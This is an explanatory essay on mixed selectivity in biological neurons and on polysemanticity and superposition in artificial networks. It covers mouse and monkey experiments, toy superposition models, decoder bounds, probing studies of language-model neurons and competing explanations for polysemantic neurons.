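In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) trained mice on a task with the structure of XOR. A mouse ran on a treadmill through a virtual T-shaped maze whose walls were black or white at the start. After a delay of about 1.2 seconds, one side turned black and the other white, and the mouse had to turn towards the colour it had seen earlier. It needed both the first colour and the later arrangement to know whether to go left or right. After two to four months of training, the mice chose correctly 90.5% of the time.

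Kira and colleagues recorded thousands of cells in the back part of the cortex. On average, the mixed cells were about six times as active on one of the four trial types as on the others, so they resembled the last cell in the table. To measure the mixing, the researchers scaled each cell's four average responses to add up to 1 and then calculated the absolute size of the interaction, |β12|, from the scaled responses. The result is 0 for linear mixing and at most 1. A cell exactly six times as active on one trial type as on each of the others would score 5/9, or 0.56, and the mixed cells averaged 0.59.

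Mixed cells were much rarer in mice that ran through the same maze without having to choose a side, and those found scored only 0.27, compared with about 0.20 for shuffled data. This kind of mixing therefore seems to develop as the mice learn the task, since seeing one colour after another is not enough to produce it.

The mixed cells were most common in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in spatial memory. They were rarest in the posterior parietal cortex, which had been a leading candidate for this role, and some appeared even in the primary visual cortex. In the retrosplenial cortex, the information per cell about the rewarded side was 86% lower on error trials. Silencing a large part of this area reduced the mice to 55.8% correct, close to guessing, so the task depends on the area. But silencing affects pure and mixed cells alike, so this result doesn't show whether the task depends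 on the mixed cells in particular.

Few cells signalled the rewarded side alone. About 85% of the cells that carried information about that side early in the decision also carried information about one or both of the colour cues. To learn only which way the mouse should turn, an observer would have to combine the activity of cells that each stood for a particular pair of cues.

### Mixing and reliability

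Mixing could be useful even if no task required XOR. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) compared how well different codes withstand noise. They considered stimuli with K features, such as shape and colour, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, every cell responds to one combination of O feature values. For shape and colour, a code of order 1 has separate cells for "square" and "red", and a code of order 2 has cells for combinations such as "red square".

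Noise causes an error when it pushes the response to one stimulus closer to the response expected for another. The distance between the most similar responses therefore matters, as does the energy the cells spend on firing. In these codes, the square of that distance divided by the energy is 2O/K, which increases with mixing because similar stimuli share a smaller fraction of their active cells. For example, a red square and a blue square each activate two cells in the pure code, but they share the "square" cell, so the energy spent on it doesn't help tell them apart. In the mixed code, each activates a single, different cell.

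If every stimulus costs the same energy, the probability of an error is approximately

P(error) ≈ N·Q(SNR·√(O/2K))

where N is the number of stimuli at the smallest distance, SNR is the population's signal-to-noise ratio, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. For three features with five values each and an SNR of 9, the formula gives the following.

| Order of the code | Cells required | Approximate error rate |
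|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 15 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 1 in 820,000 |
| 3 (fully mixed) | 125 | 1 in 82 million |

The need for more cells can outweigh this advantage. With six features of ten values each, a pure code needs 60 cells and a fully mixed code needs a million, and even silent cells use energy. For K features of n values each, Johnston and colleagues calculate that some degree of mixing is better than none once the total energy budget, which covers both upkeep and firing, reaches n²K² units.

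Mixed codes can also lead to larger errors. In a fully mixed code, every wrong answer is equally likely, so noise is as likely to make a 90° edge look like a 180° edge as a 100° one. When energy is scarce and large errors matter more than small ones, pure or partly mixed codes do better.

Johnston and colleagues also analysed 61 cells from a parietal area of monkeys that had to categorise moving dots and, on some trials, make an unrelated eye movement. Forty cells had significant pure terms and 31 had significant mixed terms. The monkeys didn't need to combine the two variables, so flexible readout doesn't explain the mixing. Reliability might explain it, but the mixing could also be a by-product of how the cells are connected.

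### Clean cells, clusters and other readouts

Tye and colleagues consider pure selectivity to be the exception in most of the cortex but common where sensory signals arrive and motor commands leave. They also point to the amygdala, a structure deeper in the brain, where some cells respond selectively to good outcomes and others to bad ones. Several of them worked on the 2013 analysis, and their review argues for mixed selectivity as well as summarising the field.

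The prefrontal cortex also contains cells tuned to a single variable. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes an experiment in which monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal cells were selective only for number or only for the decision, and others combined the two. The population represented the decision in a few dimensions that did not depend on the numbers, and a readout of the decision also worked for new pairs of numbers. A high-dimensional representation would make this generalisation harder, because it keeps every combination distinct.

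An apparently pure cell may be a mixed cell that nobody has tested thoroughly enough, as Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) point out in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*. Further study can also weaken a clean division between groups of cells. Researchers once assigned colour and shape to separate groups in the first visual areas. If the groups were separate, cells selective for colour should tend not to be selective for orientation. In *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues (2014) review later recordings in which the two kinds of selectivity were unrelated.

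*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence against a general role for nonlinear mixing. In the study, monkeys compared the locations of two stimuli shown three seconds apart. A cell counted as nonlinear mixed if its location preference depended on whether the stimulus came first or second. Only 35 of 404 prefrontal cells (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal cells (4.4%) met this criterion. The test has a 5% false-positive rate, so chance alone could account for the parietal figure.

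Dang and colleagues also found no drop in mixing on error trials, whereas the 2013 analysis did. But the average interaction score was about 1 on both correct and error trials, roughly what noise alone produces. Mixing was therefore already low, and Dang and colleagues caution that they might have missed a decline. The results conflict less than they seem to if animals develop nonlinear mixing mainly for tasks that need it. Even in this experiment, the prefrontal interaction score rose from 0.99 to 1.15 during a session as the monkeys learned where the stimuli tended to appear.

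Mixed selectivity can be organised. Vaccari and colleagues describe recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the hand or shoulder on either side of the body. Separate groups of cells represented the hand and the shoulder, and each group mixed the side of the body with whether the movement was imagined or attempted. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, found moderate interactions between the kind of object and the task in brain scans of 13 people. A scanner measures the combined activity of many cells, so interactions scattered at random would tend to cancel out. Taylor and Xu conclude that cells with similar mixing probably cluster together. Clusters make cells easier to interpret, because knowing which group a cell belongs to rules out some possible causes of its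 response.

The XOR argument assumes that the readout can only add its inputs. The branches of a nerve cell can combine inputs nonlinearly, so a downstream cell might compute XOR directly from pure cells. Kira and colleagues tested how well this could work in their mice with a nonlinear decoder. The decoder could identify the rewarded side by combining pure cells for the two cues, but mixed cells carried more information about it in three of the four areas, including two where pure cells outnumbered them. In those three areas, the information from mixed cells also fell when the mice made mistakes, while the information from pure cells did not change significantly. Mixed cells are therefore more likely to be the basis for the mice's choices, even though a sufficiently capable readout could identify the rewarded side from pure cells alone.

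### What carries over to artificial neurons

Artificial neurons produce interactions easily. If s and c are each 0 or 1, a single neuron that computes ReLU(s + c − 1) outputs s·c, the term that a linear readout needs, along with s and c, to compute XOR. A gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so its formula already includes an interaction.

*A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2021) describes a recurrent network trained to judge either the colour or the motion of dots, depending on an earlier cue. About 22% of its units responded to both the cue and the dots. One unit, for example, responded to the colour cue, to red and to green. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the activity of such a unit could not show which of these it was responding to, but that the combined activity of several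 units could.

Mixed responses alone don't show that a network has learned to use them. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 neurons in a model network had mixed selectivity. The network was a reservoir, which has fixed random internal connections, and training adjusts only its readout. We would therefore learn little about the purpose of mixed units in a language model just by finding them. Better evidence would be that the interaction appears with training, as it did in the mice, or that performance gets worse without it.

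Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity are different properties, though researchers often compare them. In these experiments, every trial includes both a stimulus and a context, and the correct action depends on their combination. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats and to cars, which need not appear together, and no known task requires the network to combine them. It may respond to both only because the network represents more features than it has neurons (superposition). A neuron can also have both properties, or have nonlinear mixed selectivity and still be monosemantic. For example, a neuron that fires only for red squares has nonlinear mixed selectivity for color and shape, but it is monosemantic if "red square" is the feature.

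Either property can make a single activation ambiguous, but the information needed to resolve the ambiguity differs. For the reversing cell, knowing the context is enough, because the context changes what a high firing rate means. A high activation of the cat-and-car neuron means "cat or car" in every context, so telling which takes evidence about the cat or the car itself, such as the activation of a neuron that responds to only one of them.

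## How the other neurons in a layer resolve the ambiguity

A neuron can help tell cats from cars even if it responds to both. Two such neurons can together distinguish them, as long as the neurons respond to cats and cars in different proportions. We can use a simple model of a layer to calculate when this works and when reading more neurons doesn't help.

### A layer as a sum of features

Suppose a layer has m neurons, and write their activations on one input as a vector h. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat this vector as a sum with one term for each feature:

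h = Σ f_i·w_i

Here f_i is the strength of feature i in the input, which is zero if the feature is absent. The feature's direction, w_i, is a fixed list of m numbers, one for each neuron, giving the amount that a unit of feature i adds to that neuron's activation. (Earlier, w stood for a neuron's input weights, which are something else.)

Only the last step has to be linear. A network may need many nonlinear steps to detect that a text is in French, but it then represents the result by adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's activations. Not every feature fits this description. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), mentions the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

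To read feature i, an observer gives each neuron a weight, collects the weights in a vector v, and adds up the weighted activations. The result has two parts:

v·h = (v·w_i)·f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v·w_j)·f_j

The first part is the signal, which equals the feature's strength if the observer scales v so that v·w_i = 1. The second part is interference from the other features. Each contributes its strength times its overlap with v, so a positive overlap raises the reading and a negative one lowers it. An absent feature contributes nothing, however large its overlap. In a real layer, a third part comes from whatever the listed features leave out.

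Reading one neuron alone is the special case in which v gives that neuron a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Other choices of v can cancel interference that a single neuron cannot avoid. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". The two neurons then compute

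h₁ = f_cat + 0.6·f_happy

h₂ = 0.8·f_happy

The first neuron is ambiguous, and the second does not respond to cats at all, but h₁ − 0.75·h₂ is exactly f_cat. Subtracting 0.75·h₂ removes the part of the first neuron's activation that has nothing to do with cats. The weights (1, −0.75) differ from the direction of "cat", but they cancel "happy" because they are at right angles to its direction.

Interference can even help when features usually occur together. "Christmas" and "December", for example, can have similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that unusual combinations, such as Christmas in July, are harder, because the overlap that helps in most texts would then inflate the reading for December.

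### Two features rotated over two neurons

Suppose two neurons each carried one feature, and we rotated the two feature directions by 45°. The neurons would then compute

h₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

h₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

Both neurons are now polysemantic. Neither activation alone determines the two strengths, but an observer who has both can undo the rotation:

f₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

f₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

This works for any strengths, including when both features are present. The directions are still at right angles, so there is no interference.

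A common measure of recovery is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a guess no better than the feature's average. If the two features are independent and have equal variance, the best linear guess at f₁ has an R² of 1/2 from either neuron alone and 1 from the pair.

Shi and colleagues use the rotated code to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. Their definition of superposition, taken from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), requires each feature's direction to overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder to recover all the features to a chosen accuracy. The rotated code does not meet the first condition, even though both of its neurons are polysemantic. So finding many polysemantic neurons does not by itself show that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

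The "cat" and "happy" code counts as superposition under this definition because its two directions overlap, but not under Elhage and colleagues' definition, which requires more features than dimensions.

The rotated code also depends on the type of neuron. When f₂ is larger than f₁, h₂ is negative. A gated neuron can output a negative value, but a ReLU neuron would output zero for all such inputs and lose the size of the difference. A layer of ReLU neurons could carry the same information with a third neuron that computes (f₂ − f₁)/√2 when that is positive.

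### Three features in two dimensions

Two neurons can also represent three features if the directions are 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each pair of directions has an overlap of −1/2. Elhage and colleagues found this triangle in small networks trained to compress sparse features into a narrow layer. Suppose no feature's strength is negative. The decoder computes w_i·h for each feature and applies a ReLU. The table shows what it recovers for five inputs.

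| True strengths (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Readings before the ReLU | Recovered strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 0) | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, −2) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (3, 1, 0) | (2.5, 0.87) | (2.5, −0.5, −2) | (2.5, 0, 0) |
| (4, 2, 1) | (2.5, 0.87) | (2.5, −0.5, −2) | (2.5, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is present, the decoder recovers it exactly, because the interference on the other two is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two equally strong features are present, the decoder identifies the right ones but halves their strengths. If one is much stronger than the other, the decoder outputs zero for the weaker one.

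When all three features are equally strong, both neurons are at zero, just as they are when no feature is present. No decoder can tell these cases apart, because the activations are the same in both. The same is true of the third and fourth rows. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount never changes the activations.

The simple decoder fails on the third row in a different way than on the fifth. Someone who knew that at least one feature was absent could recover (3, 1, 0) exactly. Every set of strengths that produces those activations has the form (3 + c, 1 + c, c), and c must be zero if at least one feature is absent and no strength is negative. The activations therefore contain enough information to recover the strengths, but the simple decoder doesn't recover them.

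These failures matter more when features often occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly two of the three are present in about 3 inputs in 10,000, and all three are present in one input in a million. Features that tend to occur together would cause errors far more often.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest code of this kind has a single number for two features of opposite sign:

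h = f₁ − f₂

One gated neuron could carry it, with a positive activation for one feature and a negative activation for the other. No second neuron is needed unless both features are present. Suppose each feature has strength 1 with probability p and is otherwise absent, independently of the other. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It makes a mistake only when both features are present, because they then cancel and it reports neither. This happens with probability p², and a feature's variance is p(1 − p), so for each feature

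R² = 1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 for features present in a tenth of inputs, 0.99 for features present in a hundredth, and zero for features present in half.

A linear decoder does much worse. Its best estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, which has an R² of 1/2 no matter how rare the features are. Half of the variance in h comes from f₂, and a linear decoder cannot filter it out. Any slope that raises the estimate when f₁ is present also lowers it when f₂ is present, even though the correct estimate in the second case is zero.

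A low score from a linear probe, a simple readout that researchers fit to activations, therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing. The choice of score matters too. In this code, checking only whether h exceeds 1/2 gives the right answer about f₁ on every input except those with both features. On the same neuron, a probe could score very well at detecting whether a feature is present but only moderately well at reproducing its value.

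Sharing the dimension reduces the expected error when the features are rare. If the neuron carried only f₁ and the decoder always output 0 for f₂, the expected squared error over the two features would be p. The shared code with a ReLU decoder has an expected squared error of 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/2. The next section covers whether training produces such codes.

### How many neurons a readout needs

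The same trade-offs apply to layers with thousands of neurons. Let d be the number of features and k the largest number present in any one input. The number of neurons needed depends heavily on k and on the decoder.

Take first a linear decoder that must recover every feature to within a tolerance ε, for every combination of up to k features with strengths between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues proved that

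m = O(k²·log d) neurons are enough, and

m = Ω((k²/log k)·log(d/k)) are necessary.

O marks an upper bound and Ω a lower bound, and both leave out constants that depend on ε. For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But doubling the number of features present at once requires nearly four times as many neurons.

The upper bound comes from limiting how much any two directions overlap. If no two overlap by more than ε/k, then k features together cause interference of at most ε. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m has to be about k²/ε². The bound also includes a factor of log d because every pair of directions must meet the limit.

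The lower bound shows that choosing the readout weights separately from the feature directions, as in the "cat" and "happy" example, cannot avoid the k² in general. With too few neurons, any large group of features must contain a pair in which one feature interferes with the readout of the other by more than ε/k. Some readout therefore receives this much interference from at least 2k features. At least k of them shift the reading in the same direction, so an input containing those k would make the reading wrong by more than ε.

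Most inputs produce less interference than the worst case. When the interference from different features has random signs, much of it cancels, and the total grows with √k instead of k. Vompa showed that if the directions are random and we fix the set of active features in advance, O(k·log d) neurons are enough for a linear decoder to succeed with high probability.

The difference is large. For a million features with 10 present at once, a tolerance of 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, Garg and colleagues' construction guarantees success on every combination with about 26,000 neurons, while Vompa's formula guarantees it on a typical combination with about 1,500. With 20 features present, the figures are about 103,000 and 3,100.

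Vompa's simulations, with up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, agreed well with a refined version of the estimate when failures were rare. They used random directions and randomly chosen active features, but neither is likely to be random in trained networks. Someone looking for inputs that cause a wrong readout could also choose features whose interference adds up.

False alarms also have one more possible source of interference than misses. All k active features can interfere to make an absent feature look present, while only the other k − 1 can hide a feature that is present.

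Decoders that exploit sparsity can recover more from the same activations. Of all the sets of feature strengths that would produce the observed activations, basis pursuit picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. With suitable directions, it recovers every combination of k features exactly from O(k·log(d/k)) neurons. Matching pursuit finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts its contribution from h, and repeats the process on what remains. On the third row of the earlier table, a version limited to positive strengths finds feature 1, then feature 2, and recovers (3, 1, 0) after refitting both strengths together.

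| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Neurons that suffice, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | every combination of up to k features | k²·log d |
| Linear | a typical combination, with random directions | k·log d |
| Basis pursuit | every combination of up to k features | k·log(d/k) |

The table has no separate row for a linear decoder followed by a ReLU. Garg and colleagues proved that the k² lower bound still holds with a bias and a ReLU when features are either present or absent. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it cannot help if interference makes an absent feature read higher than a present one. This is consistent with the large improvement in R² for two features in one dimension, because R² averages over inputs and the ReLU decoder fails only on rare ones.

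Better decoders require more information about the features. Reading one feature linearly requires only that feature's readout weights, whereas basis pursuit requires the directions of all the features. Nobody knows these directions in advance in a trained network, so researchers estimate them with methods such as sparse autoencoders.

The network is also limited in how well it can read its own features. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinearity, so it can't run basis pursuit in one step. Vompa notes that transformers can decode iteratively over several steps, which would let them use features that a linear probe would miss, but this capability isn't evidence that trained models decode this way.

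### Word pairs in early layers

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for features in real language models that have to be read from several neurons together. They studied the seven Pythia models of the time, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and are small by current standards. They used k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can use at most k neurons (k here is not the number of active features). If a probe with one neuron detects a feature as well as a probe with many, the feature may have a neuron of its own. If accuracy rises as the probe gains neurons, the information is spread across several neurons. They tested more than 100 features, with probes of between 1 and 256 neurons.

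The clearest case of joint reading came from 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together than apart. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that responded to a phrase but not to other pairs containing one of its words, and found many that distinguished the phrase from those pairs almost perfectly.

On a broader range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

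The researchers found three neurons in one layer that responded to the phrase "social security". Each also responded to other text, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "social security" drives each neuron to 4, while an unrelated phrase drives one of them to 9 and the others to 0. That one neuron is more active for the unrelated phrase, but the sum is higher for "social security", at 12 compared with 9. The sum works because all three neurons respond to "social security", while the other text they respond to is mostly different for each neuron.

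Word pairs suit this kind of code unusually well. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given word, so two phrases never occur at the same position and their interference cannot add up. Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in early layers tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as they expected of neurons that use a threshold to suppress weak interference.

The evidence does not prove superposition, because a feature can also need several neurons when it combines simpler features that each have their own neuron. The researchers' example is "living female soccer player", which a probe could detect from one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer". They could rule out a feature that is just a list of alternatives, such as "athlete" represented by a separate neuron for each kind of athlete, because only one of those neurons would be active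 at a time. Shi and colleagues point out that this test does not rule out a combination of finer features, and that the study did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

Not every neuron had to be read together with others. In middle layers, the researchers found single neurons that seemed to respond to one kind of context, including one that was active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. They cautioned that rare additional causes are very hard to rule out. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section titles, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score much.

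### What later work found

Later studies have examined more closely how early layers join pieces of text, which researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) lists the word-pair neurons among earlier findings on detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that when a tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, the whole word can usually be decoded from the last token after three to five layers.

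Busigin and Pinter's *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced where Llama2-7B combines the pieces of a split word. They split ordinary words artificially and measured how closely the model's late-layer vector for the last piece matched its vector for the intact word. The model reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructed "error" badly from "err" and "or". Since the last piece is the same, the difference must come from the first. For such pairs, copying the output of the second layer's attention from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between the two runs.

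For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. The same pattern appeared in twelve models from eight families. But Busigin and Pinter changed the MLP's whole output, so their results don't show how many neurons are involved or whether different words share them.

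Reading several units together can also help with the latents of sparse autoencoders. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a single latent detected photographs of tench, a kind of fish, with an F1 score of 0.446. Requiring five latents to be active together raised the score to 0.768. For one-star Yelp reviews, requiring three latents raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. In the sparsest autoencoders, adding latents usually made detection worse. Different latents could cover different examples of a concept, so requiring all of them to be active excluded many true cases. A sum, like the one for "social security", has less of this problem because a strong response from one unit can make up for another being inactive.

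How much a neuron needs to be read together with others also depends on the network's design. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee used k-sparse probes to compare ordinary MLP layers with the experts in mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in the experts were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts on each token.

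## Why trained networks have neurons that respond to several things

The usual explanation for why training produces neurons that mix features is that a network has more useful features than neurons. Some researchers instead attribute the mixing to chance at the start of training, or to features that lie at an angle to the neurons' axes. Since October 2026, researchers have also disagreed about whether most of these neurons are arbitrary mixtures or have meanings that developed from one another.

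### Superposition in a toy network

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to pass a list of features through a narrow layer and then restore it. The input x lists the features' strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

and training minimises the average over inputs of the loss

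L = Σ I_i·(x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. Column i of the matrix W is the feature's direction, w_i, so h is the same sum of scaled directions as in the previous section. Nobody chooses the directions by hand, because training sets W.

With two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the network represented more features when they were sparser. When every feature was always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

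This pattern follows from the loss. Two opposite features in one dimension cause errors only when both are present, so sharing the dimension lowers the loss when features are rare. A pentagon needs more sparsity because neighbouring directions are only 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, so one feature raises its neighbours' readings even when no other feature is present. A negative bias can remove this positive interference, but it also lowers the reading of the feature that is present.

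The narrow layer in this network has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are not neurons in the usual sense, and rotating them would not change the network's output. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which developed both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Some of their networks could compute the absolute values of features in superposition.

The explanation that leads most directly to reading neurons together is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. At least two features must then share a neuron, and telling them apart generally requires other neurons. An exception is a pair of opposite features on one gated neuron, since the sign distinguishes them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from this view, in which a neuron's activation contributes to several features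 of the computation and the context affects how.

### Which features share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features should share dimensions and which should not. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

The sum includes feature i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the layer does not represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. For directions of equal length in two dimensions, the formula gives the following.

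| Arrangement | Features | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|
| Right angle | 2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2/3 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2/5 |

Each row uses up both dimensions, so representing more features means a smaller share for each.

To find the best division, Scherlis and colleagues used a network whose neurons each square a weighted sum of the inputs. The network adds up the squares to approximate Σ v_i·x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. If extra capacity brings diminishing returns, the loss is lowest when one more unit of capacity would be worth the same to every feature that shares. A feature that is worth more than this even at full capacity gets a whole dimension, and one that is worth less even at zero gets nothing. In their model the result is

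C_i = (k−1)/(k−3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k−3), cut off at 0 and 1

where λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. The kurtosis k measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and 3/p for a feature that is present with probability p and normally distributed around zero when present. The formula holds for k above 3. At or below 3 there are no diminishing returns, so the most important features get a dimension each and the rest get none.

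Suppose a network has three neurons to represent six features, five with importance 1 and a sixth with importance V. If each feature is present in a tenth of inputs, the sixth gets its own dimension when V is at least about 2.3, shares dimensions with other features when V is between about 0.11 and 2.3, and isn't represented when V is lower. If the features are ten times rarer, the upper threshold rises only slightly, to about 2.5, but the lower one drops to about 0.011. So sparsity mainly allows the network to represent less important features, while the most important ones keep their own dimensions.

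*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found a similar divide in toy models with 1,000 features. More frequent features tended to be better represented, and the lengths of the feature directions clustered around 1 and 0. The fraction of features represented also changed with weight decay, a training setting that controls how strongly weights shrink. The amount of superposition therefore depends on training settings as well as on how many features there are relative to the available space.

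### Mixing with neurons to spare

A network can also produce polysemantic neurons when it has enough neurons for every feature. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Their network resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, but it has no bias and at least as many neurons as features, and each input contains a single feature. The loss on an input containing feature i is

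(1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i·w_j)² + α·‖w_i‖₁

The first term pulls the length of w_i towards 1, and the second penalises positive overlap with other features. The third is a regularisation penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights in w_i.

Training starts from random weights, so each feature begins with a small weight on every neuron. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. The largest weight therefore outgrows the others, which fall to zero, leaving the feature on one neuron. Which neuron this is depends mostly on chance, and two features sometimes end up on the same one.

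If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the overlap is positive and the second term pushes the features apart. If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and nothing in the loss separates them. With n features and m neurons, two given features land on the same neuron with probability 1/m and have opposite signs half of the time, so the expected number of such pairs is about

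n(n − 1)/(4m)

For 256 features, the expected number of pairs is 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096 neurons. Bringing it below one would take more than 16,000 neurons. The counts in the trained networks followed this trend. Lecomte and colleagues also produced incidental polysemanticity by adding noise to the hidden layer instead of using the penalty.

These neurons are polysemantic, but each can be read without looking at any others. One feature makes the activation positive, the other makes it negative, and the two never occur together in this setup, so the sign is enough to tell which one is present. This is good evidence that polysemanticity does not imply a shortage of neurons, but it doesn't show how often features share a neuron this way in large networks, where many features are present at once.

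### Features at an angle to the neurons

The rotated code in the previous section made both neurons polysemantic even though each feature had its own dimension and the two did not interfere. Scherlis and colleagues list rotation as a separate cause of polysemanticity, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity.

A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately discourages such rotations during training. If two features have non-negative strengths and a ReLU neuron each, both strengths pass through unchanged, whereas the rotated code loses information whenever its second neuron's input is negative. Thresholds are also more useful when features align with neurons, because a neuron's bias can then suppress weak interference with one feature without affecting another.

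But this is only an incentive. If large biases keep both neurons' inputs positive, the ReLU changes nothing and any rotation works equally well. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, the nonlinearity does not favour the neurons' axes, because the network sums the neurons' squared outputs and rotation does not change a sum of squares. Even a feature with a capacity of 1 can therefore spread over several neurons. According to Elhage and colleagues, the nonlinearity encourages features to align with the neurons' axes, while superposition works against this alignment.

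The early layers of InceptionV1 may contain features that no single neuron represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found curve detectors for angles that had no dedicated neuron. One possible reason is that a curve moderately excites two neurons when its angle falls between the angles they respond to most strongly. An observer could work out the angle by comparing the two activations, though neither neuron responds to unrelated things. The study also split some polysemantic neurons into purer features, which this explanation doesn't obviously account for.

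### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata worked on *Zoom In* and for years accepted superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. In an October 2026 essay, he argues that he and others misread the evidence. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a neuron starts with one meaning and branches into related ones, which can branch again. He calls this recursive generalisation. In his example from a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

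雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, includes an example from an image network. A neuron might first respond to fields of yellow rapeseed, then also to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Each step makes sense, although rapeseed and broccoli seem to have little in common.

This example also shows a weakness of the hypothesis, because an imaginative observer can connect almost any two things after the fact, given enough intermediate steps. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, since the intermediate meanings should appear in order. Cammarata reports that they did wherever he looked. Another test would be to give judges pairs of inputs from different neurons and see how often they find an equally convincing chain.

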